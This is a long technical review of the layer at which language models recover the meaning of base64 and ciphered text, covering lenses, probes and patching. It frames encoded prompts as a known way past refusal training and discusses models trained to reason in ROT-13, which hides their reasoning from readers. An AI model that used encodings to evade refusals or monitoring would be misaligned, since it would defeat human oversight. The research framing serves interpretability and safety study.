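# At what layer language models recover the meaning of base64 and ciphered text

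## Encoded text and the layers of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Most of its training data is ordinary writing, but a small share is encoded. Base64 rewrites any file in an alphabet of 64 plain characters so that it can be sent by email. ROT-13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and puzzle forums use it to keep people from reading hints by accident. Some models can respond sensibly to a message in one of these forms without first writing out the decoded version. They must then recover its meaning inside the network, which has a fixed series of layers that run in order, so one can ask at which layer the meaning appears.

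Interest in the question comes mostly from safety. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes encoded prompts as a standard test of whether that training generalises beyond the forms of text it covered. The training often fails to generalise. One proposed explanation is that the model may recover the meaning of an encoded request only after the layers that would normally trigger a refusal.

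### One sentence in four forms

Here, an encoding is any reversible rewriting of text, and the plaintext is the readable text that the encoded string stands for. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make mistakes, uses shift ciphers (also called Caesar shifts) as its running example. A shift cipher moves each letter forward a set number of places in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". ROT-13 is a shift of 13, and because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying it twice gives back the plaintext.

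| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | `Well, if they don't come, so be it.` |
| ROT-13 | `Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg.` |
| Random letter substitution | `Qkzz, ub jxkg prv'j arfk, hr tk uj.` |
| Base64 | `V2VsbCwgaWYgdGhleSBkb24ndCBjb21lLCBzbyBiZSBpdC4=` |

The first two rows come from *Embers of Autoregression*. The third uses an arbitrary key in which, for example, w becomes q, e becomes k and l becomes z. A random substitution like this has 26 factorial possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, compared with only 25 useful shifts, though the resulting text looks no stranger than ROT-13. A model cannot have learned any particular key from its training data, so it has to get the key from the prompt or infer it there. This kind of one-to-one replacement is usually called "bijection encoding".

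### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer first cuts these strings into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and passes the network their index numbers instead of letters. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair of symbols into a new symbol. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) apply it to the string aaabdaaabac. The most common pair is aa, so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, Z, giving ZabdZabac. It then replaces ab with Y, giving ZYdZYac, and ZY with X, giving XdXac, which shortens the string from eleven symbols to five. Over a large body of English, the merged symbols include common words. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 50,257 tokens, the word "the" and the space before it form a single token.

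To see what this does to the sample sentence, suppose a toy vocabulary holds every single character plus ten longer pieces: "Well", "'t", and eight that begin with a space ("if", "they", "don", "come", "so", "be", "it" and "or"). The tokenizer always takes the longest piece that fits. Dots mark the cuts and ␣ stands for a space.

| Form | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Well · , · ␣if · ␣they · ␣don · 't · ␣come · , · ␣so · ␣be · ␣it · . | 12 |
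| ROT-13 | J · r · y · y · , · ␣ · v · s · ␣ · g · u · r · l · ␣ · q · b · a · ' · g · ␣ · p · b · z · r · , · ␣ · f · b · ␣or · ␣ · v · g · . | 33 |
| Random substitution | Q · k · z · z · , · ␣ · u · b · ␣ · j · x · k · g · ␣ · p · r · v · ' · j · ␣ · a · r · f · k · , · ␣ · h · r · ␣ · t · k · ␣ · u · j · . | 35 |

The only long piece in the ROT-13 row is a false friend, since "or" is what ROT-13 makes of "be".

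Real vocabularies also contain many two- and three-letter fragments, so encoding fragments text less than it does in the toy example. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) found that GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or roughly 4.8 characters per token. Under a Caesar shift of 3, the same passage took 294 tokens, or roughly 2.1 characters per token. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4's tokenizer, Caesar text takes on average 2.48 times as many tokens as its plaintext, and Atbash text (the alphabet reversed) 2.44 times as many. The gap is regular enough that Zychlinski and Kainan could tell encoded prompts from ordinary English with more than 99% accuracy using a simple cut-off on characters per token.

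A word that is a single token in plain text becomes several tokens in cipher, and the network has to combine information from their positions before it can represent the word's meaning. The network has spelling information to work with. *Embers of Autoregression* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so such models encode the spelling of their tokens even though their input is tokens rather than letters.

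Fragmentation also comes from encoding text by letters or bytes, and a researcher can avoid it by swapping whole tokens for other tokens. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) does this while keeping tokens used after a space separate from those used without one. In Llama 3.1, for example, the word "is" has a token for each case (374 after a space, 285 without), and the paper shuffles tokens only within their own group. Experiments with token substitution therefore give the model different inputs from experiments with letter substitution, even when both are called ciphers.

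### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Each token number picks out a row in a large table. That row, a list of numbers called an embedding, is the starting vector for the token's position in the text. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 entries, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A stack of layers then changes the vectors step by step. This design is called a transformer, and nearly all the models in this literature use it.

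*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that most later work uses. Every layer has two parts. Attention takes information from the vector at one token and writes it into the vector at another. The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector rather than overwriting it, so after any layer the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

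Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course notes on interpretability, pictures the whole as a grid, with positions running across and layers running up. Write h(t, ℓ) for the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, with h(t, 0) as the embedding. Then

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + u( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) ),

where u is whatever layer ℓ adds. The inputs to u come from positions 1 to t, because these models let a token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. They all come from layer ℓ−1.

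For encoded text, it also matters that the grid's column over a token begins as that token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. As *interpreting GPT* points out, layers used to work out what the current token is are therefore not available for working out what follows.

Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 24 is at a relative depth of 0.5 in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and 0.25 in GPT-3, which has 96.

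### Why depth matters

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, the residual stream at the last fragment of the ROT-13 word "pbzr" first carries the meaning "come" after layer 20. Later positions can use that meaning only from layer 21 onward. Layer 10 at those positions can't use it, for example, because it reads only layer 9's outputs, none of which contain "come". This leaves 12 layers that can use the meaning, compared with all 32 in a plaintext sentence, where the embedding supplies the word at the start.

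He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, state the general rule that in one forward pass (one run of the network from bottom to top) information travels at most as many steps as there are layers, and a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this for Google's Gemma 3 models by counting the elementary operations that must follow one another. Their upper bound for the 27-billion-parameter model is 11,322 plus 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the text's length in tokens. Each layer contains many of these operations, but doubling the text's length adds only 20 to the bound.

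The way back to the bottom of the stack is through the output. When a model writes a token, that token joins the input and enters at the first layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, as the only route in a transformer from later layers to earlier ones. It is a narrow route. If the model starts its reply with "Sure", the first layer of the next pass receives "Sure" and nothing else that is new, and layer 10 at the new position still finds only layer-9 vectors over the ciphered words. For "come" to reach the early layers, the model has to write "come" or something that carries its meaning. (Experimental designs that feed the final vector straight back in as the next input, with no written token in between, do not obey the rule.)

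These results don't rule out decoding a cipher in a single pass. The theorems that He and colleagues prove concern tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, such as multiplying a long chain of group elements. With a known letter substitution, each letter can be decoded independently of the rest. How many layers a trained model uses to do this has to be measured.

Whether late decoding hurts performance also has to be tested, since upper layers might be able to do the same work as lower ones. The nearest evidence comes from two-step questions in plain text, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models, including LLaMA 3 8B, resolve the first step in lower layers and use the result for the second step in upper layers. It proposed that some failures occur because the first answer arrives at layers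 that no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second step. To test this, the researchers inserted a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, and the model often then gave the right answer.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation for this result, which seems to show clearly that the second step happens late. It argues that the early layers had recalled too little about the second step and that the inserted vector helped by strengthening this recall, so the improvement is weak evidence about timing. The dispute is unresolved, and neither side tested encoded text.

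### Reading, writing and decoding in the open

Studies of language models and ciphers measure at least three different things, and a layer number from one can mislead badly in another.

The question here is what a network recovers from encoded text in its prompt before any decoded word appears. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolates this unusually well. It studies two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are separate models that screen a chat model's prompts and classify them as safe or unsafe. The guards processed each prompt in a single forward pass and generated no text, so anything they recovered from an encoded prompt they recovered within their layers. However, a guard is a classifier, and Zhang and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence about the chat model behind it.

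When a model writes in cipher, the English should appear in earlier layers than the cipher, since the final layers have to produce the ciphered token. When it reads cipher, the encoded text is present in the earliest layers and the English, if the model recovers it, appears later. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, studied writing. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to write its reasoning in ROT-13 while still answering in English, then looked in its layers for the English version of the word it was about to finish. Their evidence is still useful here because reading and writing may share mechanisms, and this model also had to draw on its own ROT-13 reasoning to answer. But finding English at some layer during writing does not establish the layer at which it emerges during reading.

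A model can also decode explicitly, writing out the plaintext before doing anything else with it. *Embers of Autoregression* asked GPT-4 to do this. It decoded the ROT-13 line in the table above correctly, but turned the same sentence under a shift of 2 into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." The paper attributes the difference to familiarity, with ROT-13 about 60 times more common than ROT-2 in internet text. Producing each decoded word takes some computation, but once written, the word enters at layer 1 like any other, and the early layers can process it. A correct written translation is therefore poor evidence that the model could have used the meaning without writing it. A good final answer from a reasoning model is poor evidence for the same reason, since the model may have decoded the message in its notes.

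### The late-decoding hypothesis

The hypothesis compares two depths in the same model.

The emergence depth of the plaintext is the first layer at which a stated measure of plaintext content passes a stated threshold while the model processes the encoded request. The measure might be a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, or the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Different measures can give different layers for the same prompt, so an emergence depth is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

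The other depth concerns how models handle ordinary readable requests. Researchers distinguish a harmfulness signal, the activation patterns that separate harmful from harmless requests, from a refusal signal, the patterns that cause the model to decline. The two signals can settle at different layers. *SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on adapting how much computation each token gets, reports cases in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, yet skipping a single later layer changed the outcome. In six combinations of prompt and layer, the model complied instead of refusing. The relevant depth is therefore the last layer at which information about harmful content can still cause a refusal, which may be well above the layer where harm first becomes detectable.

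Let *e* be the emergence depth and *r* this last useful layer. The late-decoding hypothesis is that encoded requests escape refusal because *e* is greater than *r*, so the model recovers the meaning early enough to use it in a reply but too late for the layers that would have acted on it to refuse. There are two alternative explanations. The plaintext might never emerge, in which case *e* is undefined. Or it might emerge well before *r* and still produce no refusal, for instance because safety training never covered text in that form.

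## What the logit lens, the tuned lens and probes measure

The late-decoding hypothesis depends on *e*, the layer at which plaintext content emerges. A layer's activations are lists of numbers, so researchers look for meaning in them by multiplying them by a matrix or a vector and interpreting the result.

### The logit lens

The transformer's final matrix, W_U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the last vector to a standard size and multiplies it by W_U, which gives every token a score (a "logit"). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to a vector from an earlier layer:

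logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling. The researcher runs the model once, saves h_ℓ at every layer and lists the most probable tokens, without training anything.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the model's output as norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add), multiplied by W_U. The logit lens sets those later additions to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ.

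The logit lens often gives sensible results on GPT-2. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, applied it to the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the middle layers favoured words like "enormous" and "massive", which were wrong but reasonable. The post also explains that the method could have failed because a model could rotate its vectors between layers without losing information or changing the function it computes. The rotated vectors would no longer line up with the rows of W_U, so the lens would show nonsense.

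Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model modeled on GPT-3. In more than half the layers of two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. This would be a serious problem with encoded text, because if the lens shows fragments of ciphertext up to layer 20, the model may not have decoded anything yet, or the lens may only be reproducing the input.

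The logit lens can also give some tokens too much probability, whatever the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages of the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from another family, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

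### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before the final two steps:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) )

The matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the constant vector b_ℓ approximates what the skipped layers add on average. To fit them, researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. Belrose and colleagues started with values of A_ℓ and b_ℓ that left the coordinates unchanged and trained each lens for 250 steps. They trained it to match the model's output rather than the actual next word, so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything the model had not learned.

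In the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from about 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. The paper also traced the mechanism that turns "best" into "worst". The logit lens showed it only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it starting six layers earlier.

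The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's "prediction depth" as the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. They expected examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training to need more layers. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between prediction depth and how late an example was learned was 0.585 with the tuned lens, as expected, but −0.340 with the logit lens.

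However, researchers don't always want the closest match to the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one prompt, the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onward, while the logit lens, in the upper layers where it worked, showed "Mars" and then "red". They also found that in roughly the first third of the network, A_ℓ did almost nothing and the tuned lens's advantage came from b_ℓ alone. Since b_ℓ is the same for every text, that advantage did not depend on the input text.

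*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why fitting has this effect. A fitted map learns to predict what the final layer usually contains from the state of an earlier layer, so its output includes things that the layers in between have yet to compute.

### Why a working lens can miss decoded text

Both lenses show a prediction of the next token, but the question about encoded text concerns the tokens the model has just read. The ROT-13 sentence from the previous section, "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg.", contains the word "pbzr" ("come"). If the tokenizer splits that word into single letters, the correct next token is "b" at "p", "z" at "b", "r" at "z", and a comma at "r". A lens that tracked a perfect prediction would show those four tokens, and never "come", whether or not the model had understood the word.

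The same is true of plain text, where the correct prediction after "come" in this sentence is also a comma. *interpreting GPT* found that the logit lens almost never showed the input token in GPT-2's early layers. So if "come" doesn't appear over the ciphertext, there is only weak evidence that the model hasn't decoded it. Seeing "come" is much stronger evidence that it has, but a model that has decoded "if they don't" might guess "come" without reading the letters "pbzr". A good test therefore uses words that can't be guessed from the rest of the sentence.

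The choice of training text creates a further problem for the tuned lens. If the lens is trained on ordinary text, it hasn't been fitted to encoded input. A lens trained on ciphertext learns to match the model's prediction on ciphertext, which will usually be more ciphertext, so it would learn to turn a state containing "come" into a comma or the letter "z".

Gurnee and colleagues report a very similar result with a protein. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the raw sequence of a fluorescent protein, in which each letter stands for an amino acid. The tuned lens showed the next letter in the sequence, and the logit lens showed mostly noise. Their own lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts, and the model had evidently recognised what the string was. This is much like the cipher case, although amino acid letters are not a cipher, because the meaning was in the network while the next token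 was another meaningless-looking letter.

Nobody appears to have published a tuned-lens study of encoded text as of October 2026. Fang and Marks used the logit lens, on a model that was writing ROT-13. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to the base model LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, this lens matched Vicuna's output at worst 0.3 bits per byte less closely than a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. This suggests that a researcher might avoid training a lens on ciphertext by fitting it to a base model on ordinary text, then using it on a version fine-tuned to write in cipher. Learning a cipher may change a model's internal representations more than chat training does, so the researcher would need to check the lens before relying on it.

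### The Jacobian lens and other recent methods

The lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced starts from cause and effect. Suppose one nudges the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ. The final-layer vectors at t and at later positions will shift slightly in response. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each entry shifts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

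J_ℓ = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens. For encoded text, it matters that t′ also runs over later positions. At the last letter of "pbzr", "come" can score highly because the model might use the word twenty tokens later in its reply, even though the next token is a comma. The public review attributes most of the improvement over the logit lens to these later positions. It notes that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the calculation to the current position, the new lens did only slightly better than the logit lens in their quantitative tests.

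The paper compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate word best on all six sets, and the tuned lens worst. The reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but expected the Jacobian lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives.

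The Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. If a model decoded a cipher at a relative depth of 0.2, the lens might not detect it until nearly 0.4.

The lens can also show only single tokens, so when the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, it showed "phot". The logit lens and tuned lens have the same limit. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) encountered it with Hindi's Devanagari script in *The Latin Substrate*, a study of how models choose between writing systems. They used Llama 2 for their illustration because its tokenizer gives Devanagari characters their own tokens, whereas Llama 3's splits them into bytes, which makes the lens output fragmentary.

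Gurnee and colleagues also tested Caesar-cipher decoding as one of fourteen tasks in an intervention experiment. At each position, they deleted the ten most active directions identified by the Jacobian lens, sparing any that matched the model's likely next tokens. After the deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below what the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored with nothing deleted. This is good evidence that decoding depends on word-like internal representations. It doesn't show which layer the plaintext appears in, because the deletion covered a band of layers. The paper also groups the task with those that call for recall or free-form writing.

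*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a nearly exact linear version of the network for one particular input, whereas the Jacobian lens uses a single average for all inputs. Another method, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has a model describe it in words. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in their course notes, *Lenses*, that when the description makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in the original model, the model that describes the state or the prompt. With encoded text, a sensible description can also mislead, because the state might still represent ciphertext when the researcher inserts it, and the model that describes it could decode it in its own remaining layers.

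### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose the property is that a message complains about something. The researcher collects messages with and without complaints, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The probe is a vector w and a number b, fitted so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_ℓ + b)))

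is close to 1 for complaints and close to 0 for everything else. The researcher then tests it on new messages and repeats the process at every layer. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random complaint above a random message without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A concept vector is simpler to construct. One averages the activations for examples of a concept and subtracts the average for other examples. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, saved the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. Cosine similarity then measures how closely a new activation points in the same direction:

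cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can also compare the activations for an encoded sentence directly with those for its plaintext, without using a concept vector.

Cosine similarity can be high for reasons unrelated to meaning. Belrose and colleagues found that two dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate comparisons between layers. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, even though they share only the first entry. If every text produces a large first entry, any encoded sentence will look almost identical to any plain one. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine removes much of this effect, as does comparing each encoded sentence with unrelated plaintext as well as its own.

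Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. Gurgurov and colleagues took 900 sentences written in both a native script and Latin letters, averaged the activations over each sentence and trained probes to tell the scripts apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones. But Devanagari and Latin letters are different tokens, so the network had the information from the start. The low early scores must therefore reflect how the experiment read the activations.

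### Emergence depth

The emergence depth is the smallest layer ℓ at which the score s(ℓ) is at least the threshold τ.

In an invented example, a 32-layer model reads a ROT-13 sentence, and a researcher measures whether the model has recovered "come" at the last letter of "pbzr". The researcher sets a threshold of 0.9 AUROC for a probe that detects the word, and a threshold of 0.1 for the probability of "come" under the logit lens.

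| Layer | Probe AUROC | Logit-lens probability of "come" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 28 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The emergence depth is layer 10 by the probe (relative depth 0.31) and layer 22 by the logit lens (0.69). Both can be right. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and layer 10 writes a 4 into the first whenever the model has read "come" in any form. A probe with w = (1, 0) detects the word from layer 10. If the row of W_U for "come" is (0, 1), the lens multiplies that 4 by zero and doesn't detect the word until layer 22 reads the first entry and writes a 3 into the second. The model represents "come" from layer 10, but it doesn't represent the word in the form it uses to predict output until layer 22.

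Suppose that layer 16 is the last one at which information about the request can still cause a refusal. The probe detects the plaintext at layer 10 and the lens at layer 22, so the late-decoding hypothesis would fail by the probe's measure and pass by the lens's. The probe's result bears more directly on the hypothesis, because layers 11 to 16 could in principle use the information the probe detects, whatever the lens shows, though they may not.

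The measured emergence depth also depends on the threshold and the token position. At a threshold of 0.75 AUROC, the probe's emergence depth drops to layer 8. A word can be present at the positions of its own letters several layers before it reaches the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. One noisy layer can also cross a threshold by accident, which is a reason to publish the whole curve along with the first crossing.

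### Controls for encoded text

A probe that scores well on encoded text may be responding to something other than the plaintext. Letter ciphers leave spaces, punctuation and word lengths alone, and these carry some information about what a message says. One control is a version that nobody could decode, such as replacing each letter with a random one, drawn afresh every time:

`Xqpd, mr vuka wzj'c hbyo, ne gt sl.`

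The scrambled version has the same shape as the sample sentence but no recoverable content. A random substitution with a fixed key would be a weaker control, because letter frequencies in a long message can reveal the key. If a probe scores 0.8 on ROT-13 and 0.5 on the scrambled version, the difference plausibly comes from decoding. A score of 0.8 on both means the probe is detecting a pattern in the layout.

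The choice of negative examples matters just as much. Suppose all the complaints are about trains and all the other messages are recipes. A probe could get a near-perfect score even if the model had decoded only the word "genva" (ROT-13 for "train"). If the negative examples praise trains instead, the probe can succeed only by distinguishing complaints from praise. In studies of harm, the equivalent is a set of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

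Encoded text is also unusual, and a classifier can detect that from activations without detecting what the text means. Belrose and colleagues showed this with prompts containing an inserted instruction to ignore the task. They fitted outlier detectors only on the tuned lens's readings for normal prompts, and on five of nine tasks the detectors identified the altered prompts almost perfectly. Any experiment that compares encoded positives with plain negatives risks measuring how unusual the text is instead of what it means, so both classes should use the same encoding.

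The remaining control is to use a plaintext-fitted probe, which is trained on readable messages and then applied unchanged to ROT-13 messages. Many complaints about trains include the word "late", which is "yngr" in ROT-13, so a complaint probe trained on ROT-13 messages could learn to associate those letters with complaints even if the model never decodes them. A plaintext-fitted probe wasn't trained on "yngr", so it can detect the word's meaning only if the network converts the letters into something like its representation of "late".

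If a probe trained on plain text fails on encoded text, the failure is harder to interpret, because the model might represent decoded words along different directions from words it read in plain text, and the probe would miss them. A probe trained on encoded text would find them, but might also find letter patterns. Running both probes, and including the scrambled text in each test, narrows the possibilities considerably.

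### Readable information and activation patching

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available at a layer, not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. The Jacobian lens showed the name of the language at similar rates in all four tasks. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. The swap had almost no effect on the other two tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

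When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right places, but line lengths appeared in the Jacobian lens only when the researchers asked the model for the length directly. So when a lens shows nothing, the model may still be using the information in another form.

Researchers therefore use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, save an activation from one run, insert it at the same place in the other and see whether the output changes. Gurgurov and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, each pair in native and Latin script. They copied the output of one attention head at a time (a head is one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) and measured the shift in the odds of the next token being in the native script. A few heads in layers 20 to 30 had large effects. Patching the top five at every step changed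 the output from Latin letters to Devanagari every time, while patching random heads did not. In the other direction, no single head stood out. Patching one component at a time can understate the effect of a mechanism spread over many components.

Activation patching is misleading for encoded text because it can change the model's answer before the model has decoded the word. Suppose two ROT-13 messages give a shop's opening time, one as "avar" (nine) and the other as "svir" (five), and each is followed by an unencoded question asking whether the shop opens before eight. Copying the activations at "svir" into the "avar" run should change the answer from no to yes, even at layer 1, because the copied activations still contain the ciphertext and the remaining layers can decode it. The layer at which copying stops working is more useful, because by then the information needed for the answer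 has already moved to later positions.

To find the layer where a model starts using the decoded word, a researcher can take the direction that represents "nine" in readable text and remove it from the model's activations on the encoded text, one layer at a time. Before the model has decoded the word, the direction isn't present, so removing it shouldn't change the answer. If removal starts to damage the answer at layer 14, the model has the decoded word there in its usual form and uses it. Replacing the "nine" direction with the one for "five" is a stricter test, because the answer has to change in a predictable way.

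Lens readings and interventions sometimes agree closely. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing the steps, the Jacobian lens showed 21 reaching the top rank at a relative depth of about 0.71, then 42 about 0.08 later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer. But a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information. On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the known intermediate step produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. In a separate experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, 76 of 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words worked at normal strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, as could easily happen with a word that a model has only partly decoded.

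## Which encodings models can read without writing out the plaintext

If a model can't decode an encoding, there is no layer at which it recovers the text's meaning. When a probe scores at chance on ROT-13 text at every layer, the model may never have recovered the meaning at all. Before measuring layers, researchers need a behavioural test that shows the model can read the encoding and prevents it from writing out the plaintext before answering.

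### What each test lets the model write

Most tests don't stop the model from writing out the plaintext. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots one ROT-13 sentence that asked whether they understood it and, if so, to call the writer Christopher. The replies were short and mostly correct, and Sweigart concludes that even models without extended reasoning can understand the cipher. But DeepSeek worked through the sentence letter by letter in its visible reasoning and wrote out the whole plaintext before starting its reply. OpenAI's "instant" model also reasoned for seven seconds, and its reasoning included a note about decoding.

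A stricter prompt tells the model to output only the plaintext. This removes the intermediate steps, but the model still writes the plaintext one token at a time, so after the first token, the text it has already decoded makes the next token easier to guess.

*base64 qanda* is a small automated test in which both the question and the answer must be in base64, so the reply contains no plaintext. The question is what year came after the year of George Washington's birth, and the only accepted answer is `MTczMw==` (1733). A correct answer from a model with no hidden reasoning would be strong evidence of single-pass decoding. A wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the model also has to recall 1732, add one and encode the result. A less demanding test would give the model "Gur genva jnf yngr" ("The train was late") and a yes-or-no question in plain English, such as whether the train was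 on time. Answering "No" requires reading the cipher but not writing it. Guessing would be right half the time, so the test would need many such questions.

### Base64

Current commercial models decode short base64 messages almost perfectly. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and included texts with literal base64 strings as a control. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86 of 87 messages, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. All three are among their developers' smaller, cheaper models. They had the encoding rule and wrote out the message as their answer, so the test measured explicit decoding.

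Recovering a message can also involve some guessing. Tailor and colleagues changed a single character in messages hidden by various rules, turning "me" into "ne", for example. Across 58 such edits, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message 44 times and the edited one 4 times. When they replaced the whole message, the model returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It seems to have read most of each message and corrected the rest to something more likely.

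*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tests models on 1,700 strings of 34 types, including ordinary words, web addresses and random strings, which models can't guess. The models had no tools and could reply only with the encoded or decoded string. They also didn't reason in writing, although users can only minimise GPT-5's reasoning, not switch it off. Across encoding and decoding combined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perfectly correct 75.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Most models decoded better than they encoded, so the combined scores probably understate how well they read base64.

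Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded strings of about 130 random characters without error 58% of the time. It can't have memorised these strings, so it must carry out something like the decoding procedure in its layers. However, random characters have no meaning, so writing them out correctly doesn't show that the network would represent the meaning of a decoded sentence in a form it could act on.

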